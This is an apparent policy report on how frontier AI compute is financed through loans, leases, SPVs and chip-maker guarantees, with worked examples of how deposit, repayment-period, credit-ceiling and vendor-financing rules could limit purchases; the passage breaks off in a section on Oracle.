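# Restricting access to AI compute through financing and payment terms

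## How AI compute is paid for

Frontier AI compute is the advanced chips and data centres that companies use to train and run the most capable AI models. Most of these chips are graphics processing units (GPUs), a market that Nvidia dominates. Google has its own type, the tensor processing unit (TPU), which it develops with the chip company Broadcom. The hardware costs so much that many users rent it instead of buying it. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, spent $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026. By the end of June it had also signed about $321.4 billion of leases that had not yet started, as Global Data Center Hub (2026) reported in *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion*. Other companies buy the machines, largely with money borrowed against Anthropic's promise to pay rent.

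This dependence on credit gives governments a possible instrument of AI policy. A government that wanted to slow the overall build-out of AI compute, or to keep chips from particular buyers, could regulate the loans, leases and guarantees that finance purchases as well as the chips themselves. How well that would work depends on who lends to whom and what collateral secures the loans.

### One purchase, from order to repayment

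A typical borrower is a neocloud, a smaller cloud company that buys GPUs, mostly with borrowed money, and rents them out. The purchase starts when an AI developer or a hyperscaler (a very large cloud company such as Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet or Meta) signs an offtake contract, committing to pay for a set amount of computing capacity over several years. These contracts are usually "take-or-pay", so the customer owes the money whether or not it uses the machines. Customers often pay part of the money upfront. At CoreWeave, the best-known neocloud, they pay 15–25% of a contract's value at signing, according to the newsletter Data Gravity's history of the market, *How the GPU Became Collateral* (2026).

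Next, the neocloud sets up a special-purpose vehicle (SPV), a separate company that will own the machines, and assigns the offtake contract to it. Banks or private-credit funds (investment funds that make loans) commit to lend to the SPV. The order comes next and generally involves two sales. The chip maker sells GPUs to a server builder, which adds processors, memory and networking equipment and invoices the SPV for finished machines. The seller may want a deposit long before delivery. *AI chip financing*, an analysis by the law firm Pinsent Masons, lists deposits and queues for allocation among the difficulties buyers face. The lenders pay out in stages as the machines arrive, so the debt doesn't greatly exceed the value of the equipment that secures it.

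The machines often go into a data centre owned by another company, which has its own construction loans and collects rent once the space is ready. From then on, the SPV uses the customer's fee to pay rent, power and running costs, then interest and principal, and the neocloud keeps the rest. If nothing goes wrong, the debt is repaid before the contract ends and the neocloud still has some old chips to rent out.

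Even a modest order takes a lot of cash up front. Data Gravity prices 1,024 GPUs at $3.25 per GPU-hour, or about $117 million over a four-year contract. A company without a credit rating faces a down payment of 25–30%, or roughly $30 million.

### The forms of payment

A hyperscaler can pay for compute with its own cash, which leaves no lender to regulate. Until 2024, the largest technology companies covered most of their capital spending this way, according to Chicago Booth's *How Worried Should We Be About AI Debt?*. When cash runs short, they sell corporate bonds. The whole company owes that debt, and the bondholders have no claim on any particular chip, so it is hard to trace which borrowed money bought GPUs.

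A GPU-backed loan limits the lender's claim to a pool of machines and the contracts that go with them. Neoclouds use these loans because they have little else to offer as collateral. A regulator could tie this debt to chips more easily than other debt, but it is a small part of the total. Chicago Booth counts about $35 billion of loans to specialist compute providers, compared with about $520 billion of hyperscaler bonds.

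In a lease through an SPV, the SPV borrows money, buys the chips and rents them to the user. Buildings can be financed the same way. In 2025 Meta and the investment firm Blue Owl formed a venture for a site in Louisiana, and an SPV that Blue Owl created raised more than $27 billion for it. The law firm Clifford Chance's briefing *GPU infrastructure* (2026) explains how a four-year lease with renewal terms and a guaranteed residual value kept that debt off Meta's balance sheet.

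Chip makers also help their customers pay through credit, investment or guarantees, a practice called vendor financing. In 2025, Nvidia agreed to a $6.3 billion deal to buy any capacity CoreWeave could not sell through early 2032. It also offered up to $2 billion of equity to an SPV that planned to raise about $20 billion, buy Nvidia's GPUs and lease them to Elon Musk's xAI. Anthropic's prospectus names several suppliers as potential sources of such financing. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) lists potential financing of $42 billion from Broadcom, $20 billion from Google and $15 billion from Amazon.

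With customer prepayment, the buyer of capacity funds the seller instead. CoreWeave's customers prepay 15–25%, which Data Gravity compares to an equity stake in CoreWeave's equipment because the customers stand to lose that money first. A seller of scarce goods can even ask for full payment before delivery, as Nvidia has reportedly done with buyers in China.

### Why lenders rely on the contract

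Lenders against GPUs mostly lack the comparable sales data that mortgage lenders use to value houses. The broadest public record of used-GPU sales that Data Gravity found covers three years and 10,911 units, sold for $26.3 million in total, while single loans run to billions. Rental prices don't give a clear value either, because they fell from about $8 an hour in early 2024 to $1.70 in October 2025, then recovered to about $2.35 by March 2026. Nvidia, in a post that presents its chips as an investable asset, quotes the recovery but omits the fall. It also points out, fairly, that its A100 chip, released in 2020, still earns money. The investors Jim Chanos and Michael Burry, by contrast, put the economic life of a GPU at two to three years. Companies that own GPUs also disagree, with CoreWeave writing off its hardware over six years and its rival Nebius over four.

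Lenders have avoided relying on the chips' future value by requiring full repayment over the life of the loan, which bankers call full amortisation, and by sizing the payments to fit within the offtake contract. The credit news service 9fin reports that this feature helped sell a CoreWeave loan to investors whose biggest worry was what the chips would be worth when the debt came due.

Suppose the machines cost $100 million and the lender advances $70 million at 10% over four years, repaid in equal annual payments of about $22.1 million. The balance falls to $54.9 million after one year, $38.3 million after two, $20.1 million after three and zero after four. Data Gravity estimates that two-to-three-year-old hardware would fetch perhaps 30–50% of its original price in a distressed sale, so the lender is roughly covered after two years and comfortably covered after three. If the borrower had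 paid only interest, it would still owe $70 million in the fourth year, and the machines might sell for less than half of that. Fast depreciation therefore leads to short loans with large payments, which a borrower can meet only if it has a firm contract.

So lenders read the contract closely. Clifford Chance warns that service credits, the discounts a customer gets when the machines are down, can weaken a take-or-pay commitment that looks solid. Lenders also check whether the customer can cancel at will, and whether the lenders could transfer the contract to another operator if the neocloud failed. Anthropic's commitments look fairly firm by this standard. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* cites a Reuters report that about 80% of at least $518 billion in planned spending was non-cancellable or payable regardless of use.

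Even a firm promise depends on the company's ability to keep it. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* estimates that Anthropic's five largest compute deals will cost about $103 billion a year once suppliers have delivered everything, compared with revenue then running at about $46 billion a year. Lenders are counting on that revenue to grow, which is largely why chip makers have begun to provide guarantees.

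### CoreWeave's loan of August 2023

CoreWeave began as a cryptocurrency miner and was widely seen as a risky borrower when it closed a $2.3 billion loan on 3 August 2023. The investment firms Magnetar and Blackstone led the loan, and funds from BlackRock, PIMCO, Carlyle and others took part. Lenders had financed computing hardware before, but never on this scale. Data Gravity credits the deal with being the first to put both the chips and the customer contracts in one special-purpose vehicle (SPV) whose assets were legally shielded from a bankruptcy of CoreWeave itself. The lenders reportedly advanced about 70 cents for each dollar of hardware, which implies more than $3 billion of servers with Nvidia's H100 chip.

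CoreWeave's special-purpose vehicle (SPV) owned the servers, and customers bought capacity on them. Customers' payments went first toward repaying the SPV's debt, on a schedule that would pay it off before the chips became outdated. H100s were so scarce in 2023 that they sold above list price, so lenders could recover money by selling the chips if the SPV defaulted.

The loan cost CoreWeave a reported 11–14% a year all in, roughly 6 to 8.7 percentage points above the benchmark for such loans, the Secured Overnight Financing Rate (SOFR), which was about 5.3%. In March 2026 CoreWeave borrowed $8.5 billion at 2.25 points over SOFR, backed by a contract with a single hyperscaler. Two later loans, secured on broadly the same hardware, cost it much more. It paid 4.5 points over SOFR where two customers lacked an investment-grade rating, and 5.5 points where the contracts ran for only three years.

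A gap of 3.25 percentage points between loans made to one borrower within months of each other is hard to attribute to the chips. Data Gravity calls this series a controlled experiment in which only the customer and the contract vary. This slightly overstates the case, because the loans also differ in date and size, and the 2023 margin is an estimate from press reports. The newest credit agreement also suggests that the chips don't explain the gap. It doesn't mention an appraisal, a loan-to-value ratio or a residual value, so the lenders have no procedure for estimating what the chips would sell for.

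Borrowing terms have changed little since 2023 for companies without a strong customer. Lenders still quote small neoclouds interest rates 8 to 9 percentage points above SOFR.

### The SPV that leases chips to Anthropic

In June 2026 Broadcom (2026) announced a financing programme, the AI XPV Platform, with Apollo and Blackstone as its first anchor investors. Its first transaction, worth $35 billion, is meant to supply Anthropic with more than one gigawatt of TPU systems (the industry measures data centres by the electric power they draw). Quartz (2026) reported that Apollo's unit Atlas SP Partners set up the special-purpose vehicle (SPV).

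Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026), a case study from a research organisation that tracks AI computing, describes the steps. Anthropic commits to lease the systems for five years. The SPV borrows $34.5 billion in about 16 stages over a little more than a year, buying the racks as they arrive. Anthropic borrows nothing in this deal, but its rent then pays the interest and repays the principal.

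The debt comes in three classes:

| Class of notes | Amount | Interest | Broadcom's support | Order of repayment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | $6 billion | 1 point above US Treasury yields | Yes | Before B |
| A2 | $24 billion | 5.75% | Yes | Before B |
| B | $4.5 billion | 8.5% | No | After A1 and A2 |

If Anthropic stops paying, Broadcom can take over the lease or have the racks sold. The proceeds go to the A1 and A2 holders, and Broadcom covers any shortfall on their notes, up to a reported $29 billion. For example, if the SPV owed $25 billion on its A notes and $4 billion on its B notes, and the racks sold for $12 billion, Broadcom would pay the A holders the remaining $13 billion and the B holders would get nothing. The A holders are therefore lending mainly against Broadcom's credit, while the B holders rely on Anthropic and the chips. The B notes' rate is 2.75 points higher than the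 A2 notes' rate, but Broadcom's promise can account for only part of that gap because, as Epoch AI notes, some of it compensates the B holders for being repaid last.

Chicago Booth argues that Broadcom's guarantee is weakest in the conditions that would trigger it, because Broadcom's own credit depends on building AI chips, and because several AI developers defaulting together would flood the market with used hardware. If Anthropic alone defaulted while demand stayed high, Broadcom could probably pay and might re-lease the racks at a decent price, but in a general slump it would face the claims just as its sales fell.

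Project companies took on a second layer of debt, about $15.2 billion across five sites, to build data centres for the chips. They lease the space to the cloud company Fluidstack, which rents it to Anthropic. Google has agreed to cover part of Fluidstack's rent if Fluidstack doesn't pay, much as Broadcom has for Anthropic's rent.

Broadcom has since repeated the arrangement on a larger scale. On 26 October 2026, Bank of America, Blackstone, Citi and Morgan Stanley (2026) announced a $63 billion transaction in which a new SPV will buy Broadcom chips and lease them to Anthropic, with Broadcom's support equal to the senior part of the debt. Khaleej Times' *Wall Street banks, Blackstone line up $63 billion* (2026) cites sources who put that part at about $43.5 billion. It also reports a warning from the rating agency Moody's that the risk to Broadcom would grow if it did several such deals in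 quick succession. The maximum combined cost to Broadcom of the two guarantees is more than $70 billion.

Broadcom has also agreed to lend Anthropic up to $42 billion to cover about a third of the payments on a $125.2 billion TPU lease, according to TradingPedia's *Broadcom Lines Up $42B in Chip Financing for Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic would borrow the money by issuing convertible notes, which Broadcom could exchange for Anthropic shares. The notes carry 9% interest, which compounds instead of being paid in cash, according to Rijo's *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (2026). The rate rises to 13% if Anthropic misses certain revenue conditions, according to UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4B in data center commitments*, which retells a Fortune report. Where the rent goes to an SPV whose debt Broadcom also guarantees, Broadcom would be lending Anthropic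 the money that keeps the SPV's creditors from calling on that guarantee.

### Nvidia's leasing model

In August 2026, Nvidia announced that it had signed memorandums of understanding with Apollo, BlackRock, Blackstone, Brookfield, Goldman Sachs and KKR for financing platforms that would raise over $500 billion from outside investors (Nvidia 2026). The partnerships still depended on final agreements, so the terms could change.

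In the model Pinsent Masons describes, a finance vehicle buys chips from Nvidia and leases them to the user. The vehicle uses the rent to make payments on its debt, which is split into senior and junior classes and has a term of three to five years. Nvidia guarantees to the financiers that the chips will keep at least 25% of their original value throughout the lease. A company that leases the chips probably can't enforce that guarantee.

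Nvidia instead says it "may" provide residual-value support "for up to 25% of an opportunity", project by project. The two versions can give different results. If the user defaults and chips that cost $100 million sell for $15 million, a lender still owed $40 million is $25 million short. If Nvidia has promised that the chips will hold 25% of their original value, it adds $10 million and the lender loses $15 million. If it has promised to cover shortfalls of up to 25% of the project, it could pay the full $25 million. Nvidia's own wording is the better guide, though it leaves "opportunity" undefined. In both versions, Nvidia's exposure is capped at a quarter of the price, well below the share of the debt that Broadcom backs for Anthropic.

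Nvidia has been more cautious in a contract it has filed, which guarantees up to $105 billion of value in data centres that the developer SB Energy is building for OpenAI. Data Gravity read the contract and found that it covers the costs of buildings, power and transmission, but not Nvidia's own equipment.

### Where a rule could intervene

Each of the three structures has several contracts that a government could regulate, and a different party stands behind each one.

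| Point of intervention | CoreWeave, 2023 | Anthropic SPV, June 2026 | Nvidia leasing model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seller's invoice | Hardware seller to CoreWeave's SPV | Supplier of TPU racks to the SPV | Nvidia to the finance vehicle |
| Loan | Investment funds to CoreWeave's SPV | Funds and banks to the SPV, in about 16 stages | Outside investors to the vehicle |
| Lease | None on the chips; customers buy capacity | SPV to Anthropic, five years | Vehicle to the user |
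| Guarantee | None reported | Broadcom, up to $29 billion, for A1 and A2 only | Nvidia, up to 25%, case by case |
| Offtake contract | Customers' take-or-pay contracts | The lease does this job | The lease, plus the user's own customer contracts if it is a neocloud |

A rule could set how much a buyer must pay before delivery. It could also cap the size or repayment period of a loan, or the rent or length of a lease. A rule on guarantees would affect interest rates, since most of Anthropic's lenders accepted a lower rate because of Broadcom's backing. Limiting the length of offtake contracts would remove later payments that lenders count on, without regulating the loans themselves.

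The wording of such a rule would determine which deals it covers. A limit on borrowing by AI developers would not apply to either of Anthropic's SPVs, because the SPVs are the borrowers. A cap on bank lending would not have covered the 2023 CoreWeave loan, which came from investment funds, but it would cover any of the senior debt in the October deal that the three arranging banks keep. Under a lease, the finance vehicle owns the chips while someone else runs them. Pinsent Masons warns that it may then be unclear which of the two is responsible for complying with export controls, or how those controls apply when the chips go to a new user at the end of the lease.

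## How limits on credit and payment terms reduce purchases

A credit control is a government rule that directly limits the amount, terms or purpose of lending, rather than influencing lending through the general interest rate. One kind, a terms control, sets a minimum deposit or a maximum repayment period for a purchase. Governments used terms controls on consumer goods at various times between 1941 and 1982. For GPUs, a government could also require full payment before delivery, limit how much lenders put into AI, make AI loans more expensive for banks to hold, or stop chip makers from financing their customers.

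### Minimum deposits

A minimum deposit is the share of the price that the buyer must pay from its own money. A buyer with cash W and a minimum deposit share d can buy equipment worth at most W/d. With $1 billion in cash, it can order up to $6.7 billion of servers at a 15% deposit, $2 billion at 50%, and $1 billion if it must pay the whole price itself.

A minimum down payment reduces purchases only if it exceeds what lenders already require. *Nvidia GPU Debt Backstop Unleashes the AI Project Trinity* (Nishball, Cheang and Fong, 2026) puts the usual GPU loan at 70–80% of the equipment's value, so many buyers already find the other 20–30% elsewhere. A 20% minimum would therefore have little effect on most of them. Nishball, Cheang and Fong write for SemiAnalysis, a research firm that sells data and advice to GPU lenders.

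A higher minimum cash contribution would first affect buyers with little cash of their own, even if they have excellent customers. IREN, a former bitcoin miner, is buying about $5.8 billion of GPUs and related equipment to serve Microsoft. According to w.media's *IREN closes USD 3.65bn financing for Microsoft AI infrastructure deal*, IREN's loan and Microsoft's prepayments cover about 96% of the cost. That leaves IREN to find roughly $220 million.

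With a 50% minimum deposit, IREN would have been about $750 million short if Microsoft's prepayments counted toward it, and about $2.7 billion short if they didn't. There is a fair argument for not counting them, because they look a lot like a loan from the customer. Microsoft gets the money back as credits after the second year of service, according to TechInformed's *Microsoft signs $9.7 billion IREN deal for Nvidia GB300 capacity*. Some neoclouds ask for up to 100% of a one-year contract in advance, which Nishball and colleagues say can pay for a whole cluster. A deposit rule that counted such prepayments wouldn't restrict those neoclouds.

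### Maximum repayment periods

A limit on the repayment period raises the monthly payment. For a loan A at a monthly interest rate r, repaid in n equal monthly payments, each payment is:

A·r / (1 − (1 + r)^−n)

A buyer that puts 15% down on $1 billion of servers borrows $850 million. At 9% a year, or 0.75% a month, it pays about $17.6 million a month over 60 months, or about $50.7 million a month over 18 months. The shorter loan costs less in total interest, about $62 million compared with $209 million, but its monthly payments are nearly three times as large.

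Servers bought for $1 billion could earn about $32.3 million a month after housing costs if customers paid for every hour. The investment firm Wing, in *How Much Does an NVIDIA NVL72 Cost?*, estimates that a rack of 72 GPUs costs $5.68 million to buy and about $318,000 a year to house. At that price, $1 billion buys 176 racks, or roughly 12,700 GPUs. Nishball and colleagues put a six-year rental of Nvidia's GB300 at about $4 per GPU-hour. At that rate, the GPUs would bring in about $37 million a month before housing costs.

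IREN's contract implies a lower income. Microsoft will pay about $9.7 billion over five years to use $5.8 billion of equipment, which is about $28 million a month per $1 billion of equipment, or $23.2 million after the same housing costs. Both incomes cover the 60-month payment but fall far short of the 18-month one. Renting out GPUs by the year brings in more at first, about $6.75 per GPU-hour. But at 90% occupancy, that would leave less than $1 million a month after the 18-month payment, and Nishball and colleagues expect the price to fall after the first year. These figures exclude staff and repair costs.

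Nishball and colleagues report that banks also want a margin, with income of at least 1.3 times the loan payments. If the payments are too high to meet that ratio, a lender can reduce the loan until they do, and the buyer must cover the difference. The table shows the result for $1 billion of servers at 9% interest, assuming the lender lends at most $850 million.

| Maximum repayment period | Monthly payment on $850 million | Largest loan if servers net $32.3 million a month | Largest loan if servers net $23.2 million a month |
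|---|---|---|---|
| 60 months | $17.6 million | $850 million | $850 million |
| 36 months | $27.0 million | $780 million | $560 million |
| 24 months | $38.8 million | $540 million | $390 million |
| 18 months | $50.7 million | $420 million | $300 million |

An 18-month limit would work like a minimum deposit of 58–70%, even if the law didn't mention deposits. A 36-month limit would be fairly mild at the higher rent and severe at the lower one, so the same rule would restrict purchases more in a weak rental market than in a boom.

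Neoclouds whose loans run longer than their customers' contracts would be among the first affected by limits on loan length. CoreWeave's $2.6 billion loan of August 2026 runs for about five years, while the contracts behind it average about three, according to Global Data Center Hub's *The Contracts Run Three Years. CoreWeave's Newest Debt Runs Five* (2026). At 9% interest, shortening a loan of that size from 60 months to 36 would raise the monthly payment from $54 million to $83 million.

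### The two rules applied to Lambda's loan

Lambda, another neocloud, closed a $926 million loan on 27 August 2026 to buy GPU servers for a customer with an investment-grade credit rating. Lambda (2026) reports an interest rate of 3 percentage points above SOFR and full repayment by 31 December 2030. SOFR was 3.64% the day before Lambda priced the loan, according to MNI's *US 11 AUG SECURED OVERNIGHT FINANCING RATE 3.64% (+1BP VS PRIOR)* (2026), so the starting rate is 6.64%. Repaying the loan with interest at that rate in equal instalments over 52 months would cost about $20.5 million a month.

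Lambda did not announce the price of the servers. If the loan covers 80% of it, the order is worth about $1,158 million and Lambda pays $232 million itself. The next table compares those assumed terms with a 50% minimum deposit and an 18-month repayment limit. The figures for the repayment limit assume that the customer's rent can support repayments of no more than the present $20.5 million a month.

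| | Assumed present terms | 50% minimum deposit | 18-month repayment limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cash Lambda needs for the full order | $232 million | $579 million | $807 million |
| Largest order with $232 million in cash | $1,158 million | $463 million | $332 million |

The repayment limit cuts the order more here because the payment on the full loan would rise to $54.2 million a month. The deposit rule's effect depends on how much Lambda actually borrowed against the servers. If the loan covers 70% of the price, Lambda has already put in about $397 million, and a 50% minimum deposit would cut the order by 40%, compared with 60% in the table.

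### Cash in advance

Under a cash-in-advance rule, the buyer must pay in full before the seller ships or hands over the goods. Unless the rule also forbids paying with borrowed money, the buyer isn't limited to its own cash and can borrow from a bank or fund.

Borrowing at that stage is harder, though, because there are no working machines to secure the loan. For Lambda's next loan, about $1 billion in October 2026, the lenders release money only as each cluster goes into service, according to Global Data Center Hub's *How Contracts Turn GPUs Into Investment-Grade Debt* (2026). Lambda carries the risk until then. A cash-in-advance rule would force someone to provide money before the cluster is in service, which those lenders avoid doing.

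Paying in advance costs a buyer more the longer it waits for delivery. If capital costs 9% a year, paying $1 billion three months before delivery costs about $22.5 million, and paying a year before costs $90 million, all before the servers earn any rent. The cost also depends on when the rule requires payment. IREN's supplier, Dell, agreed to deliver in batches, so paying before each shipment would have cost IREN little extra. Paying for the whole $5.8 billion order at signing would have cost about $43.5 million for every month of waiting. Such a rule would affect new buyers first, because they are at the back of the queue.

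A buyer who pays upfront also takes the risk that the goods never arrive. In January 2026 Reuters reported, citing sources, that Nvidia was demanding full upfront payment from Chinese buyers of its H200 chips, partly because Chinese regulators might not allow the shipments. The story, carried by The Standard as *Nvidia requires full upfront payment for H200 chips in China sources say*, put orders at more than 2 million chips at about $27,000 each. Nvidia denied the demand, saying in Business Recorder's *Nvidia says no upfront payment needed for its H200 chips* (2026) that it "would never require customers to pay for products they do not receive". If buyers had paid the roughly $54 billion for all those orders in advance, each month's delay would have cost them about $400 million at 9% annual interest.

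### Credit ceilings

A credit ceiling limits how much a lender may lend in total, to one sector, or to one borrower. A buyer can then spend no more than its cash plus the loans it can get. With $1 billion in cash and $2 billion of available credit, it can buy at most $3 billion of servers. Without the ceiling, if lenders accepted a 15% deposit, the same cash would be enough to buy about $6.7 billion of servers.

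If a ceiling applied to credit for the whole AI sector, lenders would probably turn away small neoclouds first and keep borrowers with hyperscaler contracts, who already get the lowest rates. A ceiling per borrower would instead restrict the largest borrowers first. CoreWeave said in March 2026 that it had secured about $28 billion of equity and debt commitments in 12 months, so it would probably reach such a limit long before a small rival did.

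A ceiling on outstanding loans doesn't stop new lending. If lenders held $100 billion of new five-year loans with equal repayments of principal, borrowers would repay about $20 billion in the first year, and the lenders could lend it again. A government that wanted to stop new purchases would have to limit new loans instead.

### Higher capital charges for banks

Banks must fund part of each loan with their shareholders' money, which regulators call capital. A higher capital requirement for AI loans would increase that part. Suppose a bank uses $10 of capital for every $100 it lends, and its shareholders expect a return 8 percentage points above what the bank pays for other funds. Doubling the capital to $20 would raise the interest rate the bank needs by about 0.8 percentage points.

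On a loan like Lambda's, that would add about $350,000 to a monthly payment of $20.5 million, an increase of less than 2%. Lambda (2026) says that strong demand from investors reduced its interest rate by 0.75 points while it was selling the loan, so a short period of strong demand can nearly cancel the effect. Lambda also sold the loan to a broad group of institutional investors, and a charge on banks would affect only the part that banks kept.

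A much larger charge could matter to companies with thin profits. Nishball and colleagues model a neocloud whose pre-tax profit margin falls from 14.8% to 5.4% when its cost of borrowing rises from 5.62% to 10%, though it still makes money. In the earlier example with $32.3 million of monthly income, the interest rate on a 60-month loan could reach about 25% before the payments failed the lenders' 1.3 test.

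General interest rates have a similarly weak effect. The Federal Reserve raised its rate to a range of 3.75–4% in September 2026, according to CBS News' *Federal Reserve holds interest rates steady even as inflation remains high*. If SOFR rose by a quarter of a point as a result, Lambda's payment would go up by only about $110,000 a month. This weak effect is the main reason to consider direct limits on deposits and repayment periods if the aim is to reduce purchases.

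### Bans on vendor financing

A ban on vendor financing could raise the buyer's interest rate, reduce how much it can borrow, or leave it with a smaller deposit, depending on how the chip maker had been helping.

Nvidia's newer guarantees mainly affect how much neoclouds can borrow. Under the programme that Nishball and colleagues describe, Nvidia promises to rent a neocloud's GPUs at agreed prices, typically for six years, if other customers don't. In return, it takes a share of any rent above those prices. Lenders then set the loan amount as if Nvidia were the only customer. The Australian neocloud SharonAI has such a guarantee, worth $4.88 billion for up to 40,000 GPUs, or about $2.33 per GPU-hour.

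A ban would first affect neoclouds that rent to start-ups for a year or less, because they have no long contract to show a lender. Nishball and colleagues think a top neocloud could still borrow at about 10% without specific collateral, and that smaller ones would pay more. They also say that the cluster in their example would not exist without Nvidia's guarantee. That may be too strong, since they also describe neoclouds that fund clusters with customer prepayments, but a company with neither a guarantee nor prepayments would struggle.

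An investment by a chip maker can support orders worth more than the investment itself, because the buyer can use the money as a deposit. With a 15% deposit, $100 million of new equity from Nvidia could support $667 million of orders for its chips, compared with only $200 million with a 50% deposit. A rule requiring larger deposits would therefore weaken this kind of vendor financing without banning it.

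Lambda's case shows how hard the ban would be to define. Lambda's August loan is secured by income from a contract with a customer it did not name. Dina (2026), in *Lambda is borrowing $917m to buy chips from its investor*, cites a Bloomberg report that the customer is Nvidia. Nvidia also owns part of Lambda, supplies all its GPUs and is its largest customer. A ban on loans and guarantees would still let Nvidia promise to rent back the chips it sells to Lambda, and a lender can rely on that promise much as it would on a guarantee. Extending the ban to such contracts would remove the income that secures Lambda's loan, but it would also block contracts Nvidia signs simply because it needs the computing capacity.

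### Delay and prevention

A minimum deposit limits how much a company can order with the cash it has, so the limit rises as its cash grows. Suppose a neocloud's cash doubles every year and the minimum deposit rises from 15% to 50%. Its largest possible order falls by 70%, then returns to its earlier size after about 21 months. If cash doubles every T years and the deposit rises from d₁ to d₂, the delay is T × log₂(d₂/d₁). With the same deposit increase, a company whose cash doubles every two years would wait about three and a half years.

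This assumes that the rule doesn't slow the growth of the company's cash, which is reasonable if the money comes from new investors. It's less reasonable for a neocloud that grows by reinvesting its profits, because it earns those profits on machines it bought with credit. Suppose its servers return 12% a year after running costs and depreciation, and it pays 9% annual interest on its loans. The neocloud's own money then grows by 29% a year with a 15% deposit, but by only 15% a year with a 50% deposit. At the lower rate, it needs more than eight years to get back to its original order size.

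So the rule mainly delays companies that can attract new money, and nearly stops those that can't. A delayed company can also lose a deal permanently, since a customer that needs GPUs this year will go to another supplier. But faster chips arrive every year or two, so a buyer that waits 21 months will probably get more computing power for the same money. The delay is then shorter when measured in computing power than in dollars.

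### All buyers or named buyers

A rule for all buyers would suit a government that wanted to slow the whole build-out. It would restrict companies according to how much they rely on credit, so a harmless start-up might lose its GPUs while a cash-rich hyperscaler carried on as before. It would also reduce total purchases only if the hyperscalers didn't buy the chips that others gave up, and they might well buy them when chips are scarce. Nishball and colleagues say that chip production was the main constraint in early 2026 and that by July financing had become one of the biggest obstacles to making large-scale compute widely available. If they are right, a general rule would have reduced total purchases more in July than earlier in the year.

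A rule for named buyers would suit a government that wanted to keep chips from particular companies or countries. It would not apply to other buyers, so total sales might not fall. But it works only on targets that are short of cash. If a named company has $20 billion and wants $10 billion of GPUs, a 50% deposit makes no difference, and neither does cash in advance unless delivery is slow or uncertain. To stop that purchase, the government would have to ban the sale. Lenders and sellers would also need to know who will use the chips, which is harder when a special-purpose vehicle places the order.

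### Price or computing power

The rule also needs a measure of how much a company is buying. Price is easy to use because sellers and lenders already record it, but a fixed dollar threshold allows larger purchases of computing power as prices fall. If a 50% deposit applied to orders above $100 million and the price of computing power halved every two years, then after four years a buyer could get four times as much without owing the deposit. Large buyers also pay less for the same computing power. SemiAnalysis' *NVIDIA · Blackwell* estimates that a GB300 costs a hyperscaler $2.31 an hour to own, compared with a retail price of $5.00, so the same spending limit would allow a hyperscaler more than twice as much computing power as a buyer paying retail.

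A threshold based on computing power would avoid both problems and would cover used chips that sell cheaply. It would need a common measure for GPUs, TPUs and future chips, and someone would have to track each buyer's total purchases so that buyers couldn't evade the threshold by splitting large orders into small ones. A government could use computing power to decide which purchases the rule covers, and price to calculate the deposit.

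## How much frontier compute depends on credit

A credit control affects only purchases that depend on borrowing, and AI companies borrowed far more in 2026 than in 2025. Bloomberg counted at least $334.5 billion of bonds and loans for AI infrastructure projects by late July, compared with $185.5 billion in all of 2025, according to The Business Times' *Hong Kong data centre loan sale shows banks limiting sector exposure*. The count excludes new shares, customers' prepayments and rent owed under leases. The article does not separate spending on chips, buildings and power, or distinguish new projects from the refinancing of old ones.

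Bank of America analysts expect AI-related debt issuance to rise 31% to $685 billion in 2027, according to UA.News' *CoreWeave bond yield exceeds 16%*, which relays a CNBC report. That implies about $523 billion for 2026.

These totals don't show which purchases would have gone ahead without credit. Some companies could have paid cash but borrowed because it was cheap, while others couldn't have bought any hardware without a loan. A better guide to a buyer's dependence on credit is how much it spends compared with the cash its business brings in.

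### Hyperscalers

The four largest hyperscalers plan about $730 billion of capital spending for 2026, using the midpoint of each company's range. *五家科技巨头财报出炉，三家自由现金流为负* (王, 2026), an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, compares their latest results. In the table, free cash flow is the cash left from operations after capital spending. Amazon's quarterly spending figure comes from IBTimes UK's *Amazon Just Reported $42B in Negative Free Cash Flow*.

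| Company | Planned capital spending, 2026 | Capital spending, July–September | Free cash flow, July–September |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | about $220 billion | $77.3 billion | −$33.5 billion |
| Alphabet | $195–205 billion | $51.4 billion | −$9.1 billion |
| Meta | $135–145 billion | $34.9 billion | −$2.1 billion |
| Microsoft | $170 billion | $45.2 billion, including finance leases | +$18.6 billion |

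Microsoft's financial year starts in July, so its annual figure may not match the calendar year.

Amazon, Alphabet and Meta together took in about $119 billion in cash from their operations during the quarter, which covered 73% of the roughly $164 billion they spent. A single quarter can be unrepresentative. Amazon covered only 57% of its spending between July and September, but 80% over the previous twelve months. Alphabet's shortfall also included a $5.2 billion European Union fine and the cost of building up stocks of TPUs for sale.

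Hyperscalers had issued $296 billion of debt in 2026 by early November, according to a Goldman Sachs count reported by UA.News. That equals about 40% of the four companies' planned spending, but it overstates their need for loans. Amazon had the largest shortfall of the four in the third quarter, and over a full year its shortfall was $42.4 billion. Much of the other borrowing probably went toward replacing older debt, adding to cash reserves or preparing for 2027.

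The hyperscalers could also draw on cash or borrow more. Phillips (2026) reports in *Meta joins Big Tech's negative free cash flow club* that Meta holds over $82 billion in cash and securities, enough to cover almost ten years of shortfalls at its third-quarter rate. Patterson and Mallaby note in *Could the AI Debt Problem Create the Next Financial Crisis?* that these companies entered the AI boom with very little debt. In August 2026, one of Meta's shorter-term bonds paid investors only about 0.4 percentage points more than US government debt.

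But their dependence on credit is growing. 王 reports that the rating agency S&P expects these four companies, Oracle and SpaceX, as a group, to have negative free cash flow in 2026 and 2027, and doesn't expect a recovery until 2029. JPMorgan thinks hyperscalers' annual spending could pass $1 trillion by 2027, according to UA.News' *CoreWeave shares fall 16%, bond yields near 15%*. A ban on borrowing would therefore threaten the planned increase in spending more than its present level.

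### Oracle, AI developers and neoclouds

Oracle relies heavily on money that other companies borrow to build sites for it. About 20 banks lent $18 billion for Project Jupiter, an Oracle-linked campus in New Mexico being developed by a unit of Blue Owl, according to The Straits Times' *HSBC offloads US$300m in troubled data centre loan at steep discount*. Oracle's own bonds due in 2032 yielded 7.24% in mid-October, about half the yield on CoreWeave's.

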